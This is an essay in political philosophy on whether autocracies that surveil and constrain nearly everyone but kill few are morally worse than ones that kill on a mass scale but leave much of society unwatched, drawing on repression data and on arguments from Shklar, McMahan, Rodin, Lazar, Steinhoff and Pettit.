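# Pervasive control with little killing, or mass violence with gaps: which kind of regime is morally worse

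## The two kinds of regime and what it means to call one worse

An autocracy is a state whose public has no effective way of voting the rulers out. Controlling regimes are autocracies that kill very few people but watch and constrain nearly everyone who lives in them, down to where they work, what they may print and whether they may leave the country. Violent regimes are autocracies that kill on a large scale from time to time but lack the officials or the interest to supervise daily life, so much of society stays outside their control. Which kind is morally worse depends on how one weighs many deaths against many constrained lives. It also depends on how long each regime lasts, and one that rules mainly by massacre may fall sooner than one that learns of plots in advance.

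AI has revived the question. Watching a whole population used to take a huge number of people, who had to be paid and could change sides. Software that reads messages and recognizes faces can now do part of their work. It is still unclear whether that makes a controlling regime harder to end.

### Killing and control come apart

The contrast combines five features: how many people the regime kills, how many it controls, how deeply it controls them, how long it lasts, and how easily it can end. Breadth of control differs from depth. A state can keep a file on every adult and do little with the files, or it can control every hour of one minority's lives and ignore everybody else. The age of a regime is a poor guide to how easily it can end. East Germany's rulers celebrated forty years in power in October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. A more useful measure is the yearly chance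 of ending, the probability that the regime falls or liberalizes in a given year.

Late East Germany combined extensive control with little killing. By 1989 its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people full-time and ran well over 100,000 informers, in a country of some 16 million. Border guards still shot people who tried to leave, but in the 1980s they killed few in any one year.

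Uganda under Idi Amin, who ruled from 1971 to 1979, was close to the reverse. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, an article on how dictators' methods have changed since 1945, put political killings under Amin in the tens of thousands per year. Yet his state could barely control the economy. Farmers smuggled coffee over the border, and much of trade moved to the black market.

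Stalin's Soviet Union combined pervasive control with mass killing. Its security police recorded more than 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938 alone, while the state ran the farms, the press and a vast system of labour camps. The killing was also a means of control. In 1937, according to *Online Appendix A* to Guriev and Treisman's article, Stalin ordered two or three open show trials in each district, with reports of the executions in the local press.

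Morocco under Mohammed VI, king since 1999, has comparatively little pervasive control or mass violence. Guriev and Treisman found reports of less than one state killing a year in his reign, against about 16 a year under his father. The authorities still use short preventive detentions to disrupt opposition events, and they have charged opponents with adultery and public drunkenness.

Four hand-picked cases can't show how often killing and control go together, only that each can occur without the other. Cuba shows the same within one country. Guriev and Treisman estimate state killings in the thousands per year under Fulgencio Batista in the 1950s, fewer than 100 a year under Fidel Castro and single digits under Raúl Castro. Yet Batista's state did not reach further into Cubans' work, reading and travel than Fidel Castro's did.

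However, a regime may kill few people this year because everyone believes it would kill many if it had to. East Germans, for example, remembered that Soviet tanks had crushed an uprising there in 1953. In such a case, the low death toll is partly a result of earlier killings.

### What the counts of killing show

To find out whether dictators had become less brutal, Guriev and Treisman built a dataset of leaders who first took power after 1945 and held it for at least five consecutive years in a nondemocracy. They counted a country as a nondemocracy if its Polity rating, on a scale from −10 to +10, was below 6. They estimated the political killings under each leader up to 2015, using more than 950 sources, including truth commission reports and newspapers.

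Their broad definition includes assassinations, executions of political prisoners, and all other deaths of political prisoners in custody, even where officials blamed natural causes. It also includes the shooting of unarmed protesters, even those with purely economic demands, and killings of people for their religion. It excludes deaths in two-sided fighting. They used the midpoint where sources gave a range, calculated each leader's average per year in office, and grouped the leaders by the decade in which they came to power.

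Of the leaders who took power in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28 percent of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year fell from 59 percent of the 1970s cohort to 16 percent of the 2000s cohort. Guriev and Treisman also report a separate series on mass killings, defined as events in which state agents intentionally cause the death of at least 1,000 noncombatants from one group during a period of sustained violence. In 1992, the worst year, 33 percent of nondemocracies had a mass killing under way, compared with 12 percent in 2013.

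The decline looks real. Civil wars became rarer over the same period, but the recent fall is even steeper among leaders whose terms did not overlap with a civil war or major insurgency. Better reporting should, if anything, have raised the recent counts.

But the figures are coarse. The 2000s cohort contains 32 leaders, so 28 percent of it is about nine people, and the measure is meant only to distinguish records that differ by orders of magnitude, such as tens of thousands of killings a year under Amin and hundreds a year under Islam Karimov in Uzbekistan. An average also hides how the killing was spread over time. A ruler whose troops shoot 4,000 people in one week of a twenty-year reign gets the same score as one who kills 200 every year.

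The five-year rule matters even more for a comparison with violent regimes. It excludes Pol Pot, who governed Cambodia for less than four years, during which well over a million people died. He would have belonged to the 1970s cohort, so leaving him out does not contribute to the decline. But because the dataset drops short-lived rulers, we can't learn much from it about regimes that kill on a huge scale and then collapse.

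The data therefore show less killing, but not more control. A drop in political prisoners is equally consistent with a state that has relaxed and one that stops dissent before there is anyone to arrest. In *Surveillance of Repression*, Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025) distinguish beating or arresting protesters in the street from obstructing public space so that a protest never forms, and they treat the two as needing separate measurement. Guriev and Treisman remark that new surveillance technology has helped rulers find troublemakers before they act, but they don't count how many people live under such surveillance.

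Guriev and Treisman think the newer autocrats replaced the killing with persuasion, not pervasive control, and survive by convincing the public that they govern well. Khalilzada's review of their later book, *Spin Dictators*, gives their criteria for this sort of rule: a nondemocracy where at least one opposition party may run in national elections, at least a few media outlets criticize the government, and the state kills fewer than ten people a year for political reasons and holds fewer than 1,000 political prisoners. The media criterion alone would exclude a controlling regime in the sense used here. On the book's website, Guriev and Treisman distinguish spin dictators from both "fear dictators" like Kim Jong-un and "masters of hi tech repression" like Xi Jinping. The last group comes closest to the controlling regime, and the falling curves provide little evidence about it.

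No count seems to extend the per-leader series past 2015, and the nearest substitutes are less encouraging. In *Democracy Report 2026*, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 35 closed autocracies (their most repressive category) in 2025, up from 22 in 2019. Comparing 2025 with 2015, they find government censorship of the media substantially worse in 44 countries and the use of torture substantially worse in 33. The censorship figures measure control more directly than a body count does, but they don't show how many people the state watches.

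Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), the yearly announcement of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, reports around 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence against civilians in 2025, the most since 1994. The main cause was a massacre by a paramilitary force in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, so the rise is mostly not a return of the violent regime. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict Trends*, puts killings by governments at almost 5,900, under 8 percent of the total, though that number also rose, partly because of violence after Tanzania's election.

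In January 2026 Iranian security forces fired on nationwide protests, and estimates of the death toll still differ. The government admits to 3,117 deaths. TRT World's *At least 6,126 killed in Iran protest crackdown, activists say* (2026) reports a US-based rights group's count from later that month. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN* (2026), which summarizes the findings of a United Nations fact-finding mission, gives no final number but quotes the mission's "strong grounds to believe" that the true toll is significantly higher than the official one.

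The organization Iran Human Rights has identified more than 4,200 of the people killed in the crackdown on the January protests, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *أكثر من 4200 قتيل في قمع احتجاجات يناير بإيران* reported in September, and it places 3,356 of the deaths on 8 and 9 January. The authorities cut the internet across the country on the evening of the 8th. Witnesses told the organization that many who went out on the 9th did not know how many people the state had killed the night before. Controlling communications can therefore directly help a regime carry out a massacre, and a real regime can use both methods. Nord and colleagues class Iran as an electoral autocracy, one step above a closed autocracy, but such categories don't sort regimes by how many people they kill.

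### An invented pair

Because real cases mix the features, it helps to fix them by stipulation. Imagine two countries that differ as follows.

| | Controlling regime | Violent regime |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 million | 50 million |
| Killing | 20 people a year | 100,000 people in one massacre, every twenty years on average |
| Reach | monitors almost everyone | leaves much of society alone |
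| Yearly chance of ending | 0.5% | 5% |

If each regime's yearly chance of ending never changes, the controlling regime lasts 200 years on average and the violent one 20. Comparing their total harm then requires weighing a year of unfreedom against a death, and how to do that is a large dispute of its own.

The tenfold gap in the chance of ending is an assumption, and the results can be very sensitive to it. Guriev and Treisman report a related finding, but it concerns what happens to rulers after they leave office. Among leaders who left between 1946 and 2013, the probability of exile, prison or death within a year was 0.36 for those with no recorded political killings and 0.86 for those with more than 10,000 a year. This shows that mass killers tend to fare badly after leaving office, not that they leave soon, and Guriev and Treisman make no causal claim even about how they fare.

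The threshold of ten killings a year also does not distinguish between the two countries, since twenty a year and an average of 5,000 both exceed it.

### Interference, domination and lock-in

The controlling regime kills few people, so describing what is wrong with it requires distinguishing interference from domination. Interference means actually stopping or punishing what a person does, as when the police break up a meeting or a ministry refuses a passport. Domination means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does. A newspaper editor whose censor has never struck out a line has suffered no interference, but she is still dominated, because he could strike out any line tomorrow and she would have no recourse. She probably writes with that in mind.

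The invented controlling regime dominates nearly everyone, though it could interfere with them a lot or a little. The violent regime's rulers can send soldiers against any town, which suggests that they dominate everyone too. But they don't know what most people are saying or doing, so they have much less power over any particular person's conduct. Whether they dominate the whole population depends on how much that knowledge matters to domination.

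Lock-in is a state of affairs that can no longer be changed from within. A regime is locked in only if nothing its own people or officials could do would ever end it, though foreign armies might still do so if any foreign powers remained. A regime can last a long time without being locked in. The controlling regime in the example has a 0.5 percent chance of ending every year, so its subjects have a remote but real hope.

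### Four senses of "worse"

People who disagree about the two regimes are sometimes answering different questions.

One sense of "worse" is worse to live under. For a resident picked at random, the violent regime has some advantage. In a country of 50 million, a massacre of 100,000 kills one person in 500, and the other 499 may live largely unwatched, though many of them will be grieving or afraid. But states rarely pick victims at random. If all the dead come from a minority of one million, each member's risk in a massacre is one in ten, and the comparison is quite different for that group. So even this sense of "worse" requires a choice between judging by the typical resident and judging by the person in most danger.

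Another question is which regime is worse as an outcome for everyone over time. The answer depends on the lives of people not yet born as well as those of present residents, and therefore on how long each regime lasts. A modest loss to 50 million people, repeated in each generation for two centuries, can add up to a very large total. A person could reasonably prefer to live under the controlling regime for the next ten years and still judge it the worse outcome.

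A regime can also be worse in the sense that its rulers commit a graver wrong, which is different from producing a worse outcome. An earthquake that kills 100,000 people is a terrible outcome, but nobody has wronged the victims. Wrongs depend on what the rulers do and intend, and on what their victims could demand of them. It is less obvious that duration matters here. A dictator who orders a massacre and loses power the following week has committed no less a wrong than if he had stayed in power. So one person can call the massacre the graver wrong, and another can call two hundred years of surveillance the worse outcome, without contradicting each other.

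In the remaining, practical sense, the worse regime is the one that is more urgent to resist, either for its own subjects or for outsiders with limited means. That depends on what resistance would achieve, how many lives it would take, and what would be lost by delay. A cruel regime that is about to fall on its own may call for less effort than a milder one that isn't. Resistance has a deadline if a massacre will start next month, or if a regime is close to lock-in, even if it hasn't killed anyone yet.

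## The case that mass killing is worse

In ordinary conversation, the judgement that the violent regime is worse hardly needs defending, since that regime massacres people and the controlling one doesn't. Philosophers have still defended it, or claims close to it. One argument is that cruelty is the worst of the evils people do. Cold War opponents of nuclear weapons argued that Soviet domination would be better than death. A more recent argument starts from self-defence. If people may not kill merely to keep their political freedom, that suggests a life is worth more than that freedom. None of these arguments was made to compare two kinds of autocracy, so it isn't obvious how far they apply here.

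### Cruelty as the first evil

Judith Shklar, a political theorist and refugee from Riga, thought liberals should start from what everybody wants to avoid, not from an ideal of the good life. Kaufmann, in *Fear, liberalism of in Judith Shklar*, quotes her description of it as "cruelty and the fear it inspires, and the very fear of fear itself." Shklar called her view the liberalism of fear. The UnPopulist's *If Eliminating Fear of the State Is a Liberal Country's First Job* suggests she would have preferred an index of cruelty to the usual indexes of economic freedom.

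The comparison depends heavily on what counts as cruelty. In her essay on putting cruelty first, hosted by the magazine Dissent, Shklar defines it as wilfully inflicting physical pain on a weaker being to cause anguish and fear. A later definition, quoted in The UnPopulist, adds emotional pain, but only "secondarily". A massacre fits either definition almost perfectly. A ministry that refuses someone a passport wrongs her, but is cruel to her only secondarily, if at all. So far, the violent regime is clearly worse.

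But Shklar's formula also mentions fear. In a passage apparently by her, reproduced on a web page titled *Judith Shklar* (2006), the first right is protection against the fear of cruelty. On that view, the wrong starts before anyone gets hurt. Her 1989 essay "The Liberalism of Fear" describes acute fear as a "common form of social control" (quoted in Gambino 2018). Invernizzi (2026) ties the view even more closely to power, arguing in *Putting Public Cruelty First* that cruelty takes a specifically public form where institutions set the powerful over the weak. Few institutions do that more thoroughly than a controlling regime.

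The liberalism of fear therefore condemns more than violence, but it doesn't condemn everything that controlling regimes do, because its objection depends on whether people are afraid and what they fear. One East German in the 1980s might have kept quiet because she feared the cruelty of prison and interrogation. Another might have feared that her daughter would lose her place at university, a penalty that causes no physical pain. A third might have kept quiet out of habit, without fear. All three lived under domination, but a Shklarian can object strongly to the first case, more weakly to the second and hardly at all to the third. In practice many controlling regimes remain ready to use some cruelty, as East Germany did after 1953, and people who remember earlier cruelty have reason to be afraid. But a regime that managed to control people without frightening them would mostly escape this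 criticism.

Shklar, however, ranks cruelty first, not death. By her standard, a regime that tortures thousands of people and then releases them could be worse than one that kills as many without warning. Fear doesn't follow the death toll very closely either. If a massacre strikes a minority once in twenty years, most residents may go for long periods without thinking about it, while twenty public executions a year could frighten a whole country. Stalin's order for local show trials seems meant to create as much fear as possible with each death.

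A defender can reply that massacres also terrify the survivors, and that the victims usually die in pain. That is usually true, and it probably makes the violent regime worse by Shklar's standard in most real cases. But Shklar ranked vices, and we can't work out from a ranking how many years of fear are as bad as one killing.

Some readers have found Shklar's approach too undemanding, because a government can stop being cruel and remain unjust in other ways. Hall, in *Complacent and Conservative*, defends her against several such readings, which he considers mistaken. Douglass (2023), in *Cruelty, Injustice, and the Liberalism of Fear*, disputes the common view that her later book *The Faces of Injustice* is just another application of the liberalism of fear. If he is right, her work contains separate grounds for condemning a regime that controls people gently as unjust, but those grounds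 alone wouldn't show that it is as bad as a cruel one.

### Better red than dead

During the Cold War, philosophers compared domination with death directly. Some, such as Karl Jaspers, Sidney Hook and the early Bertrand Russell, were willing to risk nuclear war to prevent total domination. McMahan made the most careful argument on the other side in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986). He wanted to show that the United States would do better to give up its nuclear weapons than to continue deterrence, even if this made Soviet domination more likely. He left open whether a third policy, such as keeping a much smaller arsenal, would be better still. He reasoned that if nuclear war would be much worse than domination, it is worth accepting a higher chance of domination for a similar reduction in the chance of war.

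He therefore had to show that nuclear war would be worse, and he did so for three groups: people in the countries at war, people elsewhere, and future generations.

For the first group, he begins by observing that most people who lived under Soviet domination found their lives worth living, and most people in the West probably would too. A nuclear war would kill most of them, which is worse for anyone whose life under domination would have been worth living. The survivors wouldn't keep their freedom either, because any government formed after the war would almost certainly be authoritarian.

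Anthony Kenny makes the same point with an example in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985). He writes that the people of Warsaw already suffered what the British would have to suffer if they gave in to Soviet blackmail, but that nobody can believe the Poles, even in the worst days of martial law, wanted the West to end their agony by dropping a nuclear bomb on the city centre. Kenny doesn't deny that some people might sincerely prefer death to Russian rule, but he thinks this would be a personal preference that very few people share.

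The Warsaw example is persuasive, but it only compares life under martial law with certain death for everyone. It is little help in judging whether Poles would have accepted a small risk of death to be rid of the regime, and many of them took such risks. Poland under martial law was also not totally controlled, since the Catholic Church could still preach and the banned trade union Solidarity kept printing underground.

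McMahan also argues that anyone who would rather die than live under Soviet domination could still kill themselves, whereas nuclear war would give no choice to those who would have preferred to live. So people who prefer war in the name of liberty disregard the wishes of everyone who disagrees with them, which people who prefer domination don't have to do.

McMahan says that for people in countries outside the war, Soviet domination might be no worse than what many of them already had. He asks whether one would rather have been a dissident in Poland in the early 1980s or in Iran under the Shah, whose secret police was notorious for torture. He is comparing client states of the two superpowers, but this is the closest the essay comes to the choice between a controlling regime and a violent one. Many people would choose Poland. However, a violent regime is most likely to hurt dissidents, so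 someone with no interest in politics might answer differently. The Shah's Iran also had informers and censors, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate killing from control.

McMahan gives the most weight to future generations. Nuclear war might end the human race, and he thinks it considerably more important that future people exist than that they be free of Soviet rule. One objection is that nobody is worse off for never having existed, whereas people who live under domination are worse off for it. McMahan answers with an argument from Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met and married whom, and when they had children, so after a few generations nearly everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. The reason for sparing future people from domination must therefore be an impersonal one, about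 what kind of world is better. He says a world of people whose lives are worth living is better in this sense than an empty one, particularly since Soviet domination "could not be expected to last forever".

### From extinction to massacre

These arguments are much weaker when the alternative to control is a massacre rather than a nuclear war. Life under control is usually worth living, so each victim of a massacre still loses more than he would have lost under the controlling regime. But McMahan could say that a nuclear war was worse for most people because it would kill most of the population, whereas the hypothetical massacre kills one person in 500. The value of life as such doesn't settle whether the other 499 would rather live under the violent regime or the controlling one. Anyone who calls the violent regime worse overall therefore has to weigh a great loss to a few people against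 a smaller loss to many, which is the problem of adding up harms.

The point about the survivors' freedom doesn't apply to massacres. The survivors of a nuclear war would lose their freedom along with everyone they knew, but the survivors of a massacre mostly keep much more say over what work they do and what they read than people under the controlling regime have.

Most of the argument about future generations does not apply either. A massacre prevents the births of the victims' descendants, and McMahan thinks there is some moral reason to bring happy people into existence. But he denies that the loss of additional people is bad in the way extinction is. Extinction and a failure to settle a second planet might prevent the same number of lives, but he judges extinction far worse because it would also end human culture and make the last generation's projects pointless. The hypothetical massacre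 would do neither, though the massacre of an entire small people might destroy its culture.

Two centuries of control can be bad even if, by Parfit's point about identity, people born in the second century couldn't complain that it had made them worse off. McMahan himself describes a policy that benefits people now but lowers the quality of life for everyone born later. He judges it wrong even though it changes who is born and so makes none of them worse off. His remark that domination wouldn't last for ever holds in the invented case, where the regime ends after 200 years on average, but it would fail for a regime that was locked in.

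Defenders of nuclear weapons sometimes reasoned that, since each of us would risk death for our country, all of us should accept the risk of nuclear destruction. McMahan replied that a person may be willing to die only on the assumption that others will live on. That assumption holds in a massacre, where most people survive, so a citizen can coherently say that she would accept a risk of being killed, and would want her compatriots to accept it, for the sake of a freer society that would outlive them.

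Kenny discusses a limited nuclear attack that kills 20 million people in the Soviet bloc to save the West from totalitarian domination, a case between massacre and extinction. Its supporters could point out that more people died in the war against Hitler. Kenny answers that Hitler's side caused most of those deaths, and that the Allies had no justification for some of those they caused, as in Dresden and Hiroshima. His answer shows that the war's death toll is a bad standard for judging the attack, but it doesn't provide another. His other main objection, that the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, doesn't address how bad domination is.

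### When the regime closes every exit

McMahan's argument from choice assumes that people living under a controlling regime can choose to die, but a sufficiently thorough regime might prevent this. Prisons already put inmates on suicide watch and force-feed hunger strikers. If a state could do this outside prison, its subjects would lose that choice. Both regimes would then override somebody's wishes, since the massacre would kill people who wanted to live and the controlling regime would keep alive people who would rather die.

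Only a comparison of numbers would then remain, and it favours the controlling regime less than McMahan's case suggests. In a nuclear war, a majority die against their will, whereas the invented massacre kills 100,000. If more than one in 500 of the controlling regime's people would rather be dead and couldn't act on it, that regime would override the wishes of more people than a single massacre would. Few people may feel that way, as Kenny supposes, but the number needed is small.

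Even when suicide remains possible, it is an odd sort of freedom. A mother who would rather die than live under the regime may stay alive because of her children, or because the police would punish her relatives. That she could have killed herself and didn't shows at most that living under the regime was better than suicide and its consequences for her family, not that the regime respected her choice.

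Emigration is the exit most people would want, and it may be easier under the violent regime. A regime without the officials to supervise daily life usually can't seal its borders either, so people who see a massacre coming may be able to get out. East Germany, which did supervise daily life, built a wall to keep people in. The violent regime may therefore leave more choice to those who can leave in time, but it leaves none to people who don't see the massacre coming or can't afford to go.

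### The bloodless invasion

The remaining argument is that what people may do to defend political freedom indicates how much it is worth. Both law and ordinary morality require defensive force to be proportionate, which means the harm it causes must not exceed the value of what it protects. A person may kill someone who is about to kill her, but not someone who is about to steal her phone.

Rodin, in *The Myth of National Self-Defence* (2014), applies this to war. He calls an interest vital if an unjust threat to it can justify lethal force. Vital interests include life, bodily integrity, freedom from slavery and similarly profound attacks on liberty, and not being driven from one's home for a long time. He then considers the problem of bloodless invasion, in which an invader wants only territory, resources or a friendlier government. It will kill people who resist, but if nobody does, it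 will kill nobody and leave the population with a functioning state. Under traditional just war theory, the main body of thought about when war is permissible, the defenders may fight, but Rodin thinks they usually may not.

As part of his case, Rodin compares a state with Cadbury, the British chocolate maker. The philosopher Michael Walzer had argued that a state may defend itself because it protects a community with a shared way of life. Rodin says Cadbury was such a community too, with nearly two centuries of independence and Quaker values that its staff cherished. Yet when the American food company Kraft took it over in 2010, nobody thought the employees would be justified in fighting back with guns. Even if Kraft's bid had been criminal and its agents had killed a security guard while breaking into an office, force could have been justified to save the guard, but hardly to save the company's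 independence. Rodin adds that a democratic firm owned by its employees would have no better claim to use lethal force.

The comparison works well for independence as such, but less well for subjection. A Cadbury employee who disliked the new owners could resign, whereas an occupying state's subject can't, and the state can imprison or conscript him. Rodin grants that states are far more powerful than companies, but replies that people's ties to their workplace are more intimate. That reply addresses the value of belonging to a community, but does little to answer someone worried about what the new rulers will be able to do to him.

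The rest of Rodin's case concerns conditional threats, such as the highwayman's "your money or your life". The highwayman threatens the money directly and the life only if the victim resists. John Locke thought the threat to life was enough to justify killing him. Rodin draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If resistance will foreseeably lead the aggressor to kill people, the defenders must weigh those deaths against resisting, though the deaths count for less because the aggressor would do the killing. Kenny had said much the same about nuclear war, arguing that the aggressor bears the major responsibility for such deaths but that a government that foresaw them and went ahead bears some too. Rodin adds that the dead would include the defenders' own relatives, neighbours and comrades, to whom they owe a duty of care, and he thinks this more than makes up for the lesser weight given to deaths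 the aggressor causes.

In Rodin's main example, an armed man moves into your home, eats your food and makes your family do all the work, with no end in sight. He will be violent only if you resist. You could defeat him, but one of your children would probably die. Rodin expects most people to agree that you shouldn't resist until the man becomes likely to kill someone whatever you do. He rejects the reply that giving in invites further attacks, because he finds the evidence for deterrence weak and thinks a less harmful way of preventing them may turn up later. He does allow people to fight an aggressor who directly threatens many lives, and he regards a merely political aggressor as a great evil for which the world needs some remedy other than war.

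The household closely resembles a controlling regime. Rodin concedes that few families under a political aggressor would be reduced to servitude in this way, so he has made the occupation worse than his argument requires. If he is right that the child's life still matters more, the example supports the view that killing is worse than even quite severe control. But it weighs one life against the freedom of a single family, so it doesn't show which is worse when one person dies for every 500 who go free.

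### Replies to Rodin

Lazar, in *National Defence, Self-Defence, and the Problem of Political Aggression* (2014), accepts much of Rodin's reasoning but draws a different lesson. He agrees that an individual's purely political interests aren't vital. Suppose that on every election day someone has an accident outside your house, through no fault of her own, and blocks your way to the polling station, so that you will never vote again unless you harm her. Lazar thinks you still may not harm her, let alone kill her. But he also finds it hard to believe that a country isn't allowed to fight a bloodless invader, because that would conflict with international law and most people's convictions. He suggests that the fault lies with the theory that justified war is only individual self-defence on a large scale. Perhaps something is worth fighting for in war that isn't at stake when one person defends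 herself.

Other philosophers try to justify resistance without giving up that theory by arguing that the invader does threaten lives, because he will kill if anyone fights him. Lazar replies that this is often circular. If a mugger will shoot only in self-defence, the danger to your life comes only from your own attempt to kill him. You can't use that danger to justify the attempt unless you have already shown that it is permissible. Otherwise a woman could kill a man for insulting her, on the grounds that he would shoot back if she tried.

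*Toward a Collectivist National Defense* discusses Cécile Fabre's proposal for justifying the killing of invaders in stages. The defenders may first use non-lethal force to protect their political rights. If the invaders respond by trying to kill them, the defenders may then kill to save their lives. The essay objects that the defenders could still surrender at that point, so killing isn't strictly necessary. It also objects that if they do kill, they are defending their lives rather than their political rights. Similarly, a landowner may shove a trespasser, and may kill him if he then lunges with a knife, but the landowner isn't killing him for trespassing. Lazar adds that reasoning in stages could justify killing someone over a threatened pinch, if each side was sure to respond with slightly more force. The essay concludes that a real right of national defence has to rest on collective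 goods, such as a people's self-determination, whose value doesn't reduce to the interests of its members.

In *Rodin on Self-Defense and the “Myth” of National Self-Defense*, Steinhoff rejects Rodin's account of what is at stake. He argues that a mugger with a gun takes more than a pickpocket does, even if both get one dollar. The mugger controls his victim's movements and, as Steinhoff puts it, "temporarily enslaves" him. The mugger also violates the victim's honour and the legal order, which under German law a person defends along with himself. If a few minutes at gunpoint are a sort of slavery, years under a regime that decides where people work and live should count as a far worse one. That brings the harm done by a controlling regime closer to the vital interests that Rodin himself says people may defend with lethal force. Steinhoff seems right about coercion, though calling every robbery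 enslavement makes it hard to say what is special about slavery.

He also argues that people sensibly accept some deaths for the sake of things less important than life. Road traffic kills about a million people a year, and nobody proposes to abolish it. He imagines an injection that saves the noses, ears or fingers of 100,000 unconscious patients a year and kills one in 10,000 of them. Ten patients die each year, but the injection is in each patient's interest beforehand, so a law that requires it treats none of them unfairly. If saving a nose, ear or finger can justify that risk, he sees no reason why political freedom couldn't justify a similar one.

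The average yearly risk of dying in a massacre in the invented violent regime is also one in 10,000, since massacres kill 5,000 of its 50 million people each year. By Steinhoff's reasoning, a resident picked at random might rationally prefer that risk to lifelong surveillance. But the reasoning applies only if the risk is roughly equal for everyone. If all the victims come from one minority, the majority's preference gives the minority no reason to accept the arrangement. Also, nobody murders the patients, so their deaths may be unlucky but fair, while every death in a massacre is a wrong. The calculation therefore helps to judge which regime is worse to live under, but not which rulers do the graver wrong.

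### Ukraine and permanent subjugation

In *Against the Odds*, Lang (2024) tests these arguments on Ukraine's resistance to Russia. He concludes that no principle forbids Ukraine to fight, though it must take the deaths of its soldiers and civilians into account. One of his reasons is that nobody should trust a conditional threat. If a man says he is moving into your house and will kill you only if you object, he has already shown how little your life matters to him, and he will be harder to resist once he is inside. Likewise, a state willing to slaughter people to get its way may well kill or enslave them after they surrender.

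Ukrainians have a good reason to fight if they expect killings under occupation, but they are then defending their lives, so their reason doesn't show that political freedom is worth killing for. Russian soldiers' conduct in Ukraine makes that expectation reasonable, which also makes the war a poor test of what freedom alone is worth.

Lang does consider the loss of freedom alone. Losing one vote is a small matter, but an occupier might take every future vote from some 40 million people. He admits that multiplying "cuts both ways", since a war to keep those votes would also kill many people. His more promising suggestion is that long domination damages people's self-respect, which may be serious enough to justify lethal defence. He concludes that killing and mutilation clearly justify lethal resistance and the theft of a wallet clearly doesn't, but that it's "hard to say" whether permanent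 political subjugation does.

The case against a controlling regime is probably stronger than his uncertainty suggests. Lang, Lazar and Rodin mainly discuss the loss of independence or of the vote. The subjects of a controlling regime lose those and also much of their control over their work, reading and movements. An occupier that replaced the government but otherwise left people alone would be much milder.

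### What a right to kill for freedom would prove

Suppose Rodin is wrong and people may kill to keep their political freedom. How much we can infer from this about the worth of freedom depends on whom they may kill.

Permission to kill the attackers would prove fairly little. A woman may kill a man who is trying to rape her, or several men if they attack her together. It doesn't follow that escaping rape is worth more than several lives, because the attackers have made themselves liable to defensive force and their lives don't have their usual weight. Lazar allows that, on a permissive view, even a lesser interest could justify killing someone who culpably threatens it. The hundred thousand victims of a massacre have done nothing to make themselves liable, so their lives keep their full weight.

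Steinhoff separates proportionality towards an aggressor from proportionality towards bystanders. He is right to criticize Rodin for moving between them, because the death of innocent people doesn't show that it was wrong to kill the guilty one. But the distinction also limits what Steinhoff's own defence of the mugger's victim can establish. If she may shoot the mugger, then he had no right to be safe from her, but that doesn't settle how many innocent deaths her freedom could justify.

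Permission to cause the deaths of bystanders would be much stronger evidence. If a country may fight for its political freedom knowing that the war will kill thousands of civilians on both sides, then the freedom of a whole population can sometimes outweigh a number of innocent lives. That would refute the view that no amount of freedom could ever justify a death. It would still leave open how many deaths freedom can justify, since a war that is justified if it kills 5,000 innocent people may not be justified if it kills 100,000. It also wouldn't excuse rulers who massacre people, because causing deaths as a side effect is usually easier to justify than killing on purpose.

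If there is no such permission, it doesn't follow that the loss of freedom is the lesser evil. As Rodin himself says, it is wrong to kill one innocent child to save two, even though two deaths are worse than one. Whether people may kill to prevent an evil depends partly on the moral limits on killing, as well as on how bad the evil is. So someone could accept everything Rodin says about bloodless invasions, refuse to fight the controlling regime, and still think it the worse of the two regimes.

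## The case that total control is worse

A massacre kills some people but leaves most others able to live much as they did before. Those who think total control is worse say that it takes something from everyone, and that a low death toll can't make up for the loss. They disagree about what people lose: for the philosopher Philip Pettit it is independence from anyone else's will, while Hannah Arendt feared that people could lose the ability to do something new. Many of these writers were thinking of Hitler and Stalin, who also killed millions, so it is often hard to tell how much of their case depends on the killing.

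### The kindly master

A Roman slave with a kind master might choose his own work, keep what he earns and go where he likes, without ever being punished. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, follows the Romans in calling him unfree however much latitude he gets, because he has it only by his master's permission. The newspaper editor whose censor never strikes out a line is in the same position. Anyone who takes freedom to be the absence of interference has to call the slave free, or nearly so.

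In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free to do something or not do it to the extent that nobody has the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in that choice. A law that would stop a master from interfering, whatever he wanted, counts as control, but his good nature doesn't, because it could change. Complete protection is impossible, so they ask for enough that people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Pettit also limits this concern to basic liberties, such as speaking, associating and moving house, which matter for living well in a given society.

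On this account, a regime that seldom punishes anyone may dominate its subjects most. Suppose the police arrest 1,000 people a year for holding illegal meetings. Then they gain the ability to read everyone's letters, and people stop arranging meetings. Arrests fall to ten a year, even though the police now have more power over everyone. Pettit would say they also interfere more, because he counts a credible threat as interference.

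The violent regime's rulers can kill people almost anywhere, but they know too little to control what most people say or read. Philosophers disagree about whether such occasional power is domination at all. Lovett and Pettit say that a mugger dominates you if he catches you alone in a park. Gädeke (2019) thinks domination rests on social structures and distinguishes it from opportunistic power like the mugger's. An army that passes through a district once in twenty years is a bit like the mugger, though it belongs to a standing state.

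None of this shows that domination is worse than death. Lovett and Pettit grant that a slave with a kindly master may be better off than one with a cruel master, though both are dominated. They would presumably also grant that the kindly master's slave is better off than one whose master kills him. But their account increases the number of people who count as victims, because it implies that the controlling regime wrongs nearly all of its 50 million people every day, including those it has never touched.

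### Whether domination is everywhere

Some critics think Pettit's standard is impossible to meet. Niko Kolodny, a political philosopher at Berkeley, asks whether you would be encroached on if everyone else willed it, and surely you would. Your neighbours could gang up on you, and the customers in your local café could throw you out. Only their decency stops them, and republicans say that a master's decency doesn't make his slave free. If that is right, people in the best-run democracy are dominated too, so domination is not a special complaint against the controlling regime.

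Thomas Simpson made a similar objection in 2017. He added that republicans can't simply deny that unorganized groups have power, because they think one such group, the citizens, keeps the state in check partly by being able to rise against it.

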